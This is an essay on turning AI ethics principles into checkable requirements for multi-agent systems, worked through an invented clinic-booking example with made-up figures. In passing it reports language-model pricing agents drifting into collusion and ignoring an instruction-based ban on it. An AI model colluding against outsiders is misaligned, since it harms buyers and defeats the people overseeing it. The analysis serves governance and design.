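# Operationalising justice, beneficence and explicability in multi-agent AI systems

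## The principles and the systems they are applied to

Beneficence, justice and explicability are three of the five principles that recur across general statements of AI ethics. Beneficence requires that a system benefit people. Justice requires that its benefits and burdens be shared fairly. Explicability requires that people can find out how the system works and who is accountable for what it does. Operationalising a principle means turning it into requirements that a designer can implement and an auditor can check.

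Putting these principles into practice is difficult even with one program and one company behind it. It becomes harder when several programs act at once for different people, because the outcome depends on how they interact. For example, every booking program in a network can serve its own user well while the network leaves appointments empty. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), in its summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, starts from the premise that a system of individually safe and reliable agents "is not necessarily a safe and reliable system".

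### Where the principles come from

Four of the five principles come from medical ethics. In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (first edition 1979), Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed respect for autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice as the starting points for moral judgement in medicine and research. In the same years, Beauchamp was drafting the Belmont Report for a US commission on the protection of research subjects. The report has three principles and treats the duty not to harm as part of beneficence. Beauchamp and Childress made non-maleficence a separate principle because, according to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, they thought duties not to injure people were distinct from duties to help them, and more stringent.

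Beauchamp and Childress started from rival moral theories but found that they could agree on the principles. Beauchamp leaned towards consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and Childress towards an ethics of rules. This partly explains why the list is so widely used. However, their agreement did not extend to ranking the principles. They hold each one binding only prima facie, meaning that it applies unless a weightier moral consideration overrides it in the case at hand. The list therefore does not settle whether a fairer system is better than a more useful one.

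AI4People, a European initiative with a committee of twelve experts under the philosopher Luciano Floridi, compared six of the many statements of AI principles published by 2018, including the Asilomar AI Principles, the Montreal Declaration and a report from the UK House of Lords. Together the six contained 47 principles. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, argued that the four medical principles covered much of this ground but left out the need to understand AI systems and to hold someone to account for them, which all six documents mentioned in some form. They called this missing principle explicability. Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, then argued for the five principles at greater length.

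The framework spread quickly. The European Commission's expert group on AI largely adopted it in its 2019 guidelines, which influenced an OECD recommendation that reached 42 countries. Floridi chaired AI4People and also sat on the Commission's expert group, so this spread is weaker evidence of independent agreement than it looks. All six original documents also came from global initiatives or western liberal democracies, and Floridi and Cowls say the framework would gain from the views of other regions.

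### What the three principles require

In a 2016 lecture, *A Defense of Universal Principles and Common Morality in Biomedical Ethics*, Beauchamp defined beneficence as preventing and lessening harm, providing benefits, and balancing benefits against burdens and risks. The AI documents extend the principle in different ways. The Montreal Declaration refers to the well-being of all sentient creatures, the Partnership on AI to benefiting as many people as possible, and a European ethics group to good conditions for future generations. A designer who counts how many people gain and one who adds up how much they gain can both claim to follow the principle, but they may build different systems.

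Justice, in Beauchamp's wording, requires "fair distribution of benefits and burdens across all affected parties". The phrase "all affected parties" is especially important once software agents are involved, because a network of agents will usually affect some people who have no agent in it. Floridi and colleagues found three senses of justice in the AI documents: using AI to correct past wrongs such as unfair discrimination, making sure that people share the benefits, and preventing new harms such as damage to existing social structures.

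Floridi and Cowls divide explicability into intelligibility, which answers the question "how does it work?", and accountability, which answers "who is responsible for the way it works?" Intelligibility applies both to experts, such as engineers, and to lay people, such as patients and customers. A system can have one without the other. An engineer may be able to trace every step of a decision that no organisation accepts responsibility for, or a company may accept full responsibility for a system that nobody understands. Floridi and Cowls joined the two because the other principles seem to need both. People need some understanding of a system to tell whether it is doing good or harm, and they need a responsible party to put an injustice right. On this argument, explicability supports the other principles, which is one reason some critics doubt that it is a principle at all.

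Non-maleficence and autonomy still limit what designers may do in pursuit of the other three principles. A booking system that filled more appointments by leaking medical records would violate non-maleficence, however many people it helped. In AI, autonomy mostly concerns delegation. Floridi and colleagues hold that people should keep the power to decide which decisions to hand over and be able to take any of them back. Neither limit is absolute in the original medical framework, where a threat to public health, for example, can justify overriding a person's choice.

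Critics have long called principles of this kind too vague to guide action. Multi-agent systems expose a more specific gap, because the two questions, "How does it work?" and "Who is responsible?", presuppose a single system and a single party that shaped the way it works. Neither can be taken for granted in a network of a hundred programs with a dozen owners.

### Agents, principals and multi-agent systems

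An agent is software that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, the full report behind the Australian summary, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain that an agent differs from a language model answering a single prompt because it works in a loop. It plans, acts through the tools available to it, observes the outcome and repeats the cycle. Their report covers only agents based on large language models, though they note that self-driving cars and chess engines run similar loops.

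A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, as in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). Reid and colleagues add that the principal is the party to whom the agent's actions are ultimately attributable. The first definition is safer to work with, because attribution is often the hardest question after something has gone wrong, and the second settles it by definition. Affected people are a wider group than principals, and include everyone whose interests the system touches, whether or not they have an agent of their own.

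A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose decisions depend on one another. The agents need not exchange messages. Two office assistants that edit the same calendar form a multi-agent system, and so do two trading programs that react to the same prices. Because each agent's behaviour depends partly on the others, the system can behave in ways that nobody could fully predict from the design of any one agent.

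The definition covers quite different kinds of system. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes a public experiment with one kind, a team of language-model agents. Several agents shared a file system, and one asked another to use a contact list that did not exist. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it should hold 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that a real list had recently become corrupted, and the whole group dropped its work to recover it, although people repeatedly told the agents that there had never been a list. The trouble began at a handoff, the passing of information or a task from one agent to another.

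Agents with learned policies can interact without any conversation of that sort. A policy is a rule that selects an action for each situation an agent observes, and an agent can learn one through trial, error and reward. Hammond and colleagues cite experiments by Köster and colleagues (2020) in which agents trained this way established shared conventions and switched between them, even when coordinating meant doing somewhat worse on their own objectives. A message log would not show why the agents adopted such a convention.

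As an example of agents with rival owners, they point to German petrol stations, which from 2017 widely adopted algorithms that adjust prices in response to data such as past prices. These algorithms have no shared task or owner, but each responds to a market that the others help shape.

### Who can act in each setting

Whether anyone can repair a fault in such a system depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues therefore sort deployments into three settings, based on the minimum set of common rules that binds any two interacting agents.

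In a single-owner setting, one organisation deploys every agent. A typical example is an internal help desk where one agent sorts requests and others resolve them. The organisation can specify, inspect, monitor and stop any part of the system. This is true even when an outside vendor runs the underlying model, because Reid and colleagues count the organisation and its vendor as jointly deploying one agent.

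In a federated setting, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules. Each organisation governs its own agents, and a shared framework governs what passes between them. The framework does this partly through an agreement on matters such as obligations, disputes and liability, and partly through common infrastructure such as message formats, identity systems and monitoring. The participants may write the rules together, or a mediating party such as a marketplace may set them. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) gives the example of a business's agent placing a purchase order with a supplier's agent. Neither firm can inspect the other's agent unless the agreement provides for it, and neither can test the combined system without the other.

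An open setting has no common authority. Solomon gives the example of an agent that searches the web for the best price on materials and encounters sales agents, pricing bots or something malicious, with no way to verify who is behind them. The organisation that deployed the agent still controls it, and Reid and colleagues see two broad options. The organisation can restrict what its agent can do and treat every counterpart as a possible attacker, or it can adopt voluntary standards and deal only with agents that verifiably meet them. The second option needs registries of agent identities and systems for tracking reputation, which were still largely immature in August 2026. Building them falls to standards bodies, consortia and regulators, and no company can do it alone.

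A system can leave the single-owner setting without its owner noticing. Suppose a shop builds a service agent for human customers, and a customer sends their own agent instead. The system now contains an agent that the shop does not govern, and the system can fail in ways the shop never tested for. Reid and colleagues give this warning, though it is hard to reconcile with their remark elsewhere that an organisation enters a setting by its own choice.

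The warning matters because firms that never planned a multi-agent system may well end up with one when customers' agents interact with their own. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026 and found that companies rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. Customer-service systems made up of several agents often had only one active at a time. The main exception was programming, where coding agents handed parts of a job to other agents to work on in parallel. Consumers, meanwhile, had begun to send their own agents to companies' services, and in January 2026 Mastercard launched a system in Australia that lets cardholders authorise an agent to buy things for them.

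### Three ways for agents to fail together

The three settings show who can step in, but not what is likely to go wrong. Hammond and colleagues classify failures by whether cooperation between the agents is desirable and how far their goals coincide.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite compatible goals. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated it with two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model now several generations old. They trained one copy on American driving conventions, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. Both copies had the goal of clearing the road. The models failed in 2 of 40 simulations without this training and in 31 of 40 with it. The results show that two agents can block an emergency vehicle even when each follows a good rule. They don't show how often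 such failures happen on real roads, because the researchers deliberately gave the models conflicting conventions.

Conflict arises when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome of such a situation, such as a war or an overfished lake, where someone could be made better off without making anyone else worse off. In a benchmark called GovSim, Piatti and colleagues (2024) had language models share a fishery, a pasture and a limited capacity for pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Hammond and colleagues also describe an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This helps the user, but other diners find the restaurants full, and if enough people use such assistants,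 the restaurants end up with empty tables.

Collusion is cooperation between agents that harms people outside the group. The standard case is a market in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level, which is why economists have studied German petrol stations. Collusion can arise without anyone ordering it, because a pricing algorithm may learn that matching a rival's price increases is more profitable than undercutting them. It is then hard to speak of an intention to collude, so the word describes a pattern of behaviour and its effects.

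The distinction affects which failures better agents would fix. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents improve at communicating and at predicting one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because the agents' goals themselves conflict with the outcome people want. Making every agent faithful to its principal is not enough either, because faithful agents will pursue diverging goals where their principals' interests diverge. The classification has a gap because it sorts failures by goals, and some failures have more to do with incompetence or weak security. Hammond and colleagues treat those separately, as risk factors.

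### An invented example: booking clinic appointments

The following example and its figures are invented. Three clinics together offer 64 specialist appointments a week. In one week, 100 patients each need one appointment, so at least 36 must go without under any allocation rule. Of the 100 patients, 70 use a paid booking agent and 30 use a basic free one. Each patient is the principal of the agent that books for them. The agents never communicate, but they still form a multi-agent system because an appointment held by one agent is unavailable to the others.

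Only the paid agents can hold several slots at once. The clinics set one booking rule that every agent must follow, which makes the setting federated, with the clinics as the mediating party. The clinics consider three rules.

Rule 1 allows multiple holds, so a paid agent can reserve several slots while its user decides, then release the spare ones, sometimes too late for anyone else to use them. Rule 2 allows each patient one hold and allocates slots by lottery. Rule 3 also allows each patient one hold, and adds short-notice offers to fill slots that come free late.

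| Booking rule (invented figures) | Slots used, of 64 | Used by the 70 paid-agent patients | Used by the 30 free-agent patients |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rule 1: multiple holds | 45 | 38 | 7 |
| Rule 2: one hold each, with a lottery | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| Rule 3: one hold each, with short-notice offers | 62 | 50 | 12 |

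## Turning a principle into a requirement

The clinics cannot choose a booking rule from the three principles alone. A manager could cite beneficence for Rule 3, which fills the most appointments, or justice for Rule 2, which treats the two groups of patients most evenly. To choose, the clinics need requirements, which are conditions that someone can check and that the system can fail. "The network shall be fair" is not a requirement, because no booking record could show that the network had broken it.

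There is some evidence that ethical statements change little by themselves. *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) cites a 2018 survey that gave ethical dilemmas to software engineering students and professional developers. It found no statistically significant difference between the answers of those who had first seen a code of ethics and those who had not.

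### Six steps

The published methods differ a good deal, but together they suggest a procedure with six steps:

1. List the affected people, including those with no agent of their own.
2. Interpret the principle for the domain, by saying what counts as a benefit, a fair share or an explanation there.
3. State a claim about the system that could turn out to be false.
4. Choose a measure and a threshold.
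5. Name the evidence that would show whether the system meets the threshold.
6. Name an owner, who must act if it does not.

In the invented booking example, those affected include the 100 patients, the clinics' staff, the referring doctors and the companies that supply the agents. The clinics could interpret justice as priority for the sickest patients or for those who have waited longest. If they decide instead that a patient's chance of an appointment should not depend on which agent the patient can afford, the claim is that patients with free agents get appointments about as often as patients with paid ones. The measure is the difference between the percentage of each group that uses an appointment, and the clinics set the threshold at 5 percentage points. The evidence comes from attendance records. The owner is a named manager at the clinics, because the clinics write the booking rule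 and no agent company can change it.

The clinics make most of the moral decisions in step 2. If they had chosen to prioritise the sickest patients, the measure would not include the type of agent.

Step 4 also involves hidden choices. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, asks for every measure to be reported with its unit, numerator, denominator, data source, reference value and measuring interval. The denominator matters a lot because if the clinics count only the patients who were still looking for an appointment at the end of the week, the figures leave out everyone who gave up.

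### What the published methods supply

For steps 2 and 3, a designer can start from an existing list. *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) adapts the European Commission's guidelines to break each principle into smaller requirements. Beneficence becomes consulting the people the system will affect, protecting fundamental rights, checking the supply chain's use of energy and resources, and tying the system to a clear benefit. Justice becomes seven requirements, including accessibility, avoidance of unfair bias, and redress when things go wrong. Explicability becomes traceability, explainability and interpretability.

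The list is a useful reminder of what might otherwise be forgotten, but most of its entries are only partly specified. Nobody can test a system for "avoidance of unfair bias" until somebody decides which groups to compare, on what measure, and how large a difference is too large. The grouping is also somewhat arbitrary. Auditability and redress are listed under justice, although the five-principle framework that Floridi co-wrote puts accountability under explicability. Two teams that divide the principles between them could easily duplicate work, or each assume the other is doing it.

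Morley and colleagues also made a grid of the five principles and seven stages of development, then searched 425 sources for tools to fill it. The tools clustered around explicability, especially statistical methods for explaining a finished model's output. Almost all the tools for beneficence belonged to the early planning stages. Most tools protected individuals more than groups. The review is seven years old, but the bias toward individuals matters for multi-agent systems, where a harm such as empty appointments shows up only in the total.

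Developers also paid uneven attention to the principles. Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Reliability and safety came up in 19 of the interviews, fairness in 10, and contestability (people's ability to challenge a decision) in 8. The interviewees picked the principles most relevant to their own work, so these figures partly reflect what this one agency builds.

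One plausible reason for the unevenness is that the principles call for different kinds of evidence. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, treat fairness, reliability and well-being much like ordinary software qualities, which engineers specify early and then validate. They treat transparency, contestability and accountability as functions that the system or an organisation has to provide. In the booking example, the clinics can count filled appointments from their records. For a lost referral, somebody must provide the service of tracing it, and the evidence is a log of how quickly they did so.

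Meeting every requirement on a list doesn't show that a system is acceptable. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim in a stated context. Safety engineers have long written such cases for oil platforms and aircraft. Here the top-level claim is that using the system is ethically acceptable, which Porter and colleagues define as meaning that no affected group could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it.

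Their argument starts with separate sections on benefit, harm and autonomy, which produce tables of, respectively, who gains, who bears the remaining risk and whose choices the system restricts. The section on justice then considers the three tables together and applies fairly concrete tests: no group may bear only risk, anyone who bears risk for a minimal benefit must receive compensation, and the system must not entrench existing inequalities. Rule 1 might well fail the last test, since it gives the fewest appointments to patients who don't pay for an agent. Porter and colleagues illustrate the argument with an imagined robo-taxi service, and they admit that they have not yet defined how to measure most of the quantities involved. The pattern is strong on steps 1 and 3 but leaves step 4 largely open.

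Taddeo and colleagues focus on who decides and when. Their method, written for defence, has three stages, all carried out by an independent ethics board. In the abstraction stage, the board divides the system's life into steps, from procurement to retirement, and notes who is accountable and what could go wrong at each. It then interprets each principle by its purpose, much as a constitutional court reads a constitution, and writes requirements that a project must meet before moving to the next step. Finally, it balances the principles by setting tolerance thresholds, which determine how strictly each requirement applies in a given use. A supplier's poor record-keeping might be tolerable in a logistics system but not in a weapon. Taddeo and colleagues deliberately leave verification to the institution that adopts the method, so step 5 has to come from elsewhere.

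Setting thresholds means deciding whether a good result on one measure can make up for a bad result on another. Ahn's scheme, which spreads requirements over four layers (norms, data, model and governance), handles this in two stages. The first stage excludes any option that fails a minimum condition, such as respect for a fundamental right or a working route for appeals, however well it does otherwise. Missing data counts as "undetermined", never as a pass. The second stage compares the remaining options on measures that can be traded off against each other, such as performance, accessibility and cost.

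The order can change which rule the clinics choose. A weighted score could rank Rule 3 first if the weight on the gap between patients was small enough, because Rule 3 fills two more appointments than Rule 2. If the gap is a minimum condition, Rule 3 is ruled out, since 71% of paid-agent patients and only 40% of free-agent patients use an appointment under it. The scheme does not specify which measures should be minimum conditions. Ahn has serious violations of rights in mind, and it is not obvious that unequal access to appointments is one of them. The scheme is also purely conceptual, and nobody has tested whether it leads to better decisions.

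### Does agreement on principles count for anything?

Mittelstadt (2019) argues in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that the apparent consensus on AI principles hides deep disagreement. Words like "fairness" and "dignity" are essentially contested concepts, meaning people can sincerely and rationally interpret them in conflicting ways. The conflict appears only when someone has to build something. Everyone at the clinics may endorse justice while one manager means equal chances for the two groups of patients and another means treating the sickest first. These interpretations lead to different booking rules, and agreeing on the word "justice" gives no reason to prefer either one. Mittelstadt concludes that consensus on a principle does not carry over to the requirements people derive from it. Each step of the derivation therefore needs its own justification.

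Medical principles are equally vague, but doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and for generations review committees, licensing boards and sanctions have tested their interpretations of these principles. In 2019, Mittelstadt found nothing comparable in AI development. The EU's AI Act has since entered into force, in August 2024, though Ahn notes that amendments have postponed its requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. According to *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024), the publication of AI guidelines peaked around 2018, and many AI ethicists now consider a focus on high-level principles insufficient at best.

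Bioethicists reply that principles should never have been expected to guide action on their own. The philosopher Henry Richardson set out the alternative, specification, in *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990). Specifying a norm means narrowing it by adding who must do what, when and how, while staying faithful to the original norm. For example, "Be fair" might become "a patient's chance of an appointment must not depend on the agent they use". The second statement doesn't follow logically from the first, because it contains a new decision. But unlike weighing principles privately in each new case, specification produces a rule that other people can criticise.

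Specifying a principle answers the charge of vagueness fairly well. Mittelstadt concedes that, at best, vague concepts let people fit requirements to their context. Specification does much less to answer the charge about justification, since two teams can specify the same principle in incompatible ways and both be faithful to it. The usual test in bioethics is whether the specified rule coheres with the other principles one accepts and the facts of the case. That may be enough for one hospital with one ethics committee. But several organisations with different commitments can each pass the test and still disagree, and in a multi-agent system their agents have to interact despite that disagreement.

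Specification may also never be finished. Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, defends the thesis that no set of rules can fully capture how moral properties depend on ordinary facts. If that is right, a network could meet all its requirements and still wrong someone, so people need a way to challenge its decisions even when it meets them all.

The reply successfully defends principles as a starting point, but it puts the burden on whoever has to specify them. Porter and colleagues' claim seems about as strong as it should be. They were answering another critic, Munn, who had called AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. They say only that principles can make a credible and promising contribution once someone works them into a practicable framework, and they allow that other approaches could work.

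### Agent, protocol or outcome

A requirement on a single system clearly applies to that system, but with many agents the designer has to choose whether it binds each agent, the protocol between them (the rules for what they exchange and share), or the outcome of the whole system. *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022) makes a similar distinction between micro ethics, which concerns a single agent's decisions, and macro ethics, which concerns the governance of the system. Methods written for a single system tend not to make this distinction clearly. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that their robo-taxi example does not separate the safety of the vehicle from the safety of the traffic.

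The clinics could write a requirement at any of the three levels:

- Each agent must release a slot as soon as its user decides against it.
- The protocol must allow each patient only one hold.
- The network must fill at least 58 of the 64 appointments.

Requirements on agents are the easiest to test and enforce, because each agent has an owner who can examine it in isolation. But the system can still produce a bad outcome even when every agent meets its requirements. Under Rule 1, a paid agent that holds several slots does just what its user wants, and 19 of the 64 appointments still go unused. A requirement on the outcome captures what beneficence is about, but no single agent can meet it, so nobody is responsible for it until someone agrees to be. A requirement on the protocol binds everyone who joins, without anyone having to inspect anyone else's agent, but it covers only what passes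 through the protocol. For example, a limit of one hold per patient doesn't stop someone from holding two slots by registering under different names.

The setting determines which of these levels are available. A single owner can use all three. A federated agreement can fix the protocol and make someone responsible for the outcome. In an open setting, an organisation can bind only its own agent and cannot guarantee an outcome.

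Where there is a choice, it makes sense to fix the outcome first, then derive requirements for the protocol and the agents, and record why meeting them should produce that outcome. This reasoning may be wrong, so the outcome threshold has to stay in force alongside the derived requirements. The derivation is especially hard for justice. Separate checks of the paid and free agents could show that each group treats all its users alike, even though the gap between the two groups under Rule 1 is 31 percentage points. That gap cannot sensibly be divided into a share for each agent.

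### A chain of handoffs

Reliability is easier to divide. Suppose, still in the invented example, that a separate chain of agents carries referrals from family doctors to the clinics, and that 20 referrals a week are flagged "urgent". Each referral goes through five handoffs, and each handoff keeps the flag 99% of the time. Checking each handoff separately would show 99% success, but only 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, of the flags survive all five. About one urgent referral a week therefore reaches the clinic looking like a routine one.

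If the clinics want 99.9% of flags to get through all five handoffs, each handoff must keep about 99.98% of them (the fifth root of 99.9%). The permitted failure rate per handoff falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 5,000, and the expected loss falls to about one referral a year.

To show with 95% confidence that the agents meet this target of no more than one failure in 5,000 handoffs, a tester needs about 15,000 handoffs without a failure. The chain carries only 100 flagged handoffs a week, so collecting that many in live operation would take almost three years, even if the tester pooled all five links. Artificial test referrals would be quicker. It may be easier still to put the requirement on the protocol. The flag could sit in a field that every agent must pass on and none may edit, or the clinics could compare the flags they receive with the flags the doctors sent.

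The multiplication assumes that errors are independent, meaning that surviving one handoff doesn't change a flag's chance of surviving the next. Agents built on the same model may not have independent errors, because they may all fail on the same unusual wording. This can make the total look better. If all five agents failed on exactly the same 1% of referrals, 99% of flags would survive, and the clinics would lose one roughly every five weeks. But the losses would keep falling on the same kind of patient, such as those whose doctor writes in an unusual style. Adding a sixth agent to check the others might not help either. With independent errors and a 1% miss rate, it would catch 99 of every 100 lost flags, but it might catch none if it failed on the same wording as the others. The clinics need to measure survival across the whole chain, and to look at which patients lose their flags as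 well as how many.

### The thresholds and who may set them

The invented example uses these three thresholds from here on. All of them bind the outcome of the whole network.

| Principle (invented example) | Measure | Threshold | Evidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Appointments used each week, of 64 | At least 58 | Attendance records | The clinics |
| Justice | Gap between the shares of paid-agent and free-agent patients who use an appointment | At most 5 percentage points | Attendance records, matched to type of agent | The clinics |
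| Explicability | Time taken to find where an urgent referral lost its flag | Two working days, for every lost referral | Flags sent compared with flags received, and handoff logs | The clinics, using logs that each agent's operator must supply |

The requirement must include both the beneficence and justice thresholds, because a network that left every appointment empty would have a gap of zero between groups and so meet the justice threshold. Of the three booking rules, only Rule 2 meets both, with 60 appointments used and 60% of each group served.

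For the explicability threshold, the two days must start when the referral reaches the clinic without its flag. If they started when someone noticed the loss, a network that never looked for lost flags would pass every week. The clinics must therefore compare the flags sent and received every working day.

The principles do not determine any of these numbers, and whoever sets them largely decides the result. If the clinics allowed a gap of 35 points, Rule 3 would also pass, and it would win because it fills more appointments. Compared with Rule 3, Rule 2 gives six more appointments to patients with free agents and eight fewer to patients with paid ones. The paid-agent patients can object that more people lose than gain. The free-agent patients can answer that nobody's medical need depends on a subscription. Both objections seem reasonable, so Porter and colleagues' test of whether either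 group could reasonably reject the trade-off helps to frame the dispute but does not settle it.

The clinics can set the thresholds because they write the booking rule. They also have a financial interest in the thresholds, because full clinics bring in money whoever fills them. The companies that sell paid agents have an even clearer conflict of interest, because they sell an advantage in booking. Patients with free agents have the most to lose and probably have no organisation to represent them.

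Taddeo and colleagues would give the decision to a board that is independent of the institution and includes representatives of everyone affected. They warn that practitioners left to themselves may choose the most convenient interpretation, and that institutions tend to leave interpretation to employees who lack the expertise and resources for it. Porter and colleagues want the most vulnerable groups to be well represented, and an independent person such as an ethicist to stop the richest and loudest participants from dominating. Both proposals rely on participants reaching agreement, which is difficult when eight appointments for one group are at stake. Independence is also hard to achieve. The UK Ministry of Defence sponsored Taddeo and colleagues' research, and Taddeo sits on the ministry's ethics advisory board.

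The clinics could sensibly divide the decisions. Doctors and nurses know best how dangerous a lost flag is and how fast someone must trace it. The permitted gap determines which patients go without, so a board that includes both groups of patients should set it. The agreement between the clinics and the agent companies should name that board before any results come in. It should also adopt Ahn's rule that organisations keep a history of every change to a threshold, so that nobody can quietly change one after seeing the results. In an open setting there is no such agreement, so affected people have to rely on the law.

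## How to specify and measure beneficence

The clinics' first threshold is that patients use at least 58 of the 64 appointments each week. It depends on decisions about whose benefit counts and what the clinics accept as a sign of benefit.

### Whose benefit to count

A measure of beneficence should count affected people, not agents or their principals. If it counted agents, someone who ran five of them would count five times and someone without one would not count at all. Counting only principals, the people the agents act for, would leave out everyone else the agents affect. This is more tempting than counting agents, because a company can easily check how well its agent served its principal.

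A simulated market gives an idea of how much this matters. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had language-model agents set prices for four competing firms. The firms are the principals, and the buyers have no agents. At the competitive price of 1.33, no firm could earn more by changing only its own price. At the monopoly price of 2.05, the firms' combined profit is highest. The table compares the two prices, with the buyers' surplus (what the goods are worth to buyers minus what they pay) calculated from Lee's demand formula.

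| Per potential buyer, in the model's currency | Competitive price | Monopoly price |
|---|---:|---:|
| Firms' combined profit | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Buyers' surplus | 1.02 | 0.36 |
| Total | 1.35 | 1.16 |

At the monopoly price, profits more than double, but buyers lose almost two-thirds of their surplus. Total surplus falls by more than a tenth because nearly a quarter of potential buyers buy nothing. An auditor who counted only the effects on principals would report the rise in profits but not these losses.

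### Welfare functions and proxies

A welfare function is a rule that turns the outcomes of all affected people into one ranking of options. The simplest one adds the outcomes up:

W(x) = u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)

Here uᵢ(x) is how well person i does under option x. Adding these values lets one person's gain offset another's equal loss, so the clinics need a separate requirement for justice.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) gives a fully specified measure of consumer welfare in a simulated market, built at Microsoft, where customers' agents order from businesses' agents. A customer's utility is the value of the order times its fit, minus the price. Fit is 1 if the order includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise, and the value is twice the average price of the items. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities. Because the calculation is explicit,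 anyone can check it and see that it excludes the businesses' profits and assigns no value to a meal with one dish missing.

The clinics' function is cruder, counting a patient who uses an appointment as 1 and everyone else as 0. This proxy leaves out how urgently each patient needed to be seen, how long they waited, whether they saw the right specialist, and how much work late cancellations made for staff. The clinics could improve their score by filling empty slots with unnecessary check-ups.

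These omissions can change the ranking. Suppose an appointment does three times as much good for an urgent patient as for a routine one. Rule 3 fills two more appointments than Rule 2, but if Rule 2 reached two more urgent patients than Rule 3, it would do more good. The clinics should record urgency alongside attendance and check whether their preferred rule still does the most good under every plausible weighting of urgent against routine appointments.

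Measuring beneficence by asking users whether they are satisfied is risky. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents based on the company's Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs that didn't lead to real exchanges, Anthropic randomly gave some people a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model obtained $2.68 more when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one of these runs and the weaker model in another, 11 preferred the weaker model's results. The participants were volunteers trading cheap goods with colleagues, so they may have been unusually relaxed about prices, but the survey still missed a disadvantage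 that showed up in the transaction records.

Participation is another weak proxy for beneficence. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares simulated agents with people in the same experimental market. The agents took part at higher rates than the people, and often nearly all of them did, but their trade was much more concentrated.

### The multiple-holds dilemma

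Once they have a measure, the clinics can ask why Rule 1 does so badly. In the invented example, a paid agent under Rule 1 can hold one slot or several. The table shows its user's chance of using an appointment.

| Invented figures | Other paid agents hold one slot | Other paid agents hold several |
|---|---:|---:|
| This agent holds one slot | 60% | 23% |
| This agent holds several | 80% | 54% |

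Holding several slots is better for the user in both columns, so every paid agent does it. The result is an equilibrium, because no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. But the paid agents' users end up with a 54% chance, when they could all have had 60%, and the chance for patients with free agents falls from 60% to 23%. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off than they could have been.

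All 70 paid agents would pass a test of service to their own users, while the network misses its threshold by 13 appointments.

The price of anarchy measures how much a system loses in this way:

price of anarchy = best attainable welfare ÷ welfare at the worst equilibrium

The definition uses the worst equilibrium because some systems have several, and a designer can't assume that the agents will settle on a good one. The clinic example has only one, which fills 45 appointments. The best of the three rules fills 62, so the price of anarchy is 62 ÷ 45, or about 1.38. A value of 1 would mean that self-interested choices filled as many appointments as the best rule.

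Any flaw in the welfare function affects the ratio, which also depends on what counts as attainable. Comparing Rule 1 with all 64 slots would give a ratio of 1.42, while comparing it with Rule 2, the only rule that meets both the beneficence and justice thresholds, would give 1.33. An auditor who reports a price of anarchy should therefore state which alternative was used for the comparison.

### Remedies and their costs

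To solve the dilemma, the clinics have to change the agents' incentives, restrict their options or remove their control over the allocation. More capable agents would not solve it, because the paid agents already make the best choice available to them.

One way to change incentives is to share rewards. The clinics could pay the agent companies according to how many appointments are used across the whole network, so an agent that wasted slots would reduce its own company's pay. However, one agent among 70 barely affects the total, so the incentive is weak unless a company runs many of them. Users may also object to an agent that gives up their slot for a stranger. The effect also depends on who shares the reward. If Lee's four firms pooled their profits, their agents would have a strong incentive to charge the monopoly price.

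The clinics could instead charge for extra holds, to reflect the harm to other patients. Suppose a patient values getting an appointment at £100. When everyone else holds several slots, doing the same raises the patient's chance of an appointment by 31 percentage points, which is worth £31, so only a charge above £31 would stop it. When everyone else holds one slot, the advantage is 20 points, and a charge just above £20 is enough. The clinics would therefore need a higher charge to end multiple holds than to prevent their return. But a patient willing to pay £300 would keep the extra holds until the charge reached £93, and willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as need.

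Charges also need someone to enforce them. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested ways of governing language-model agents that decide how much their firms produce. According to Lee, an external enforcement mechanism reduced collusion, while a ban written into the agents' instructions did not.

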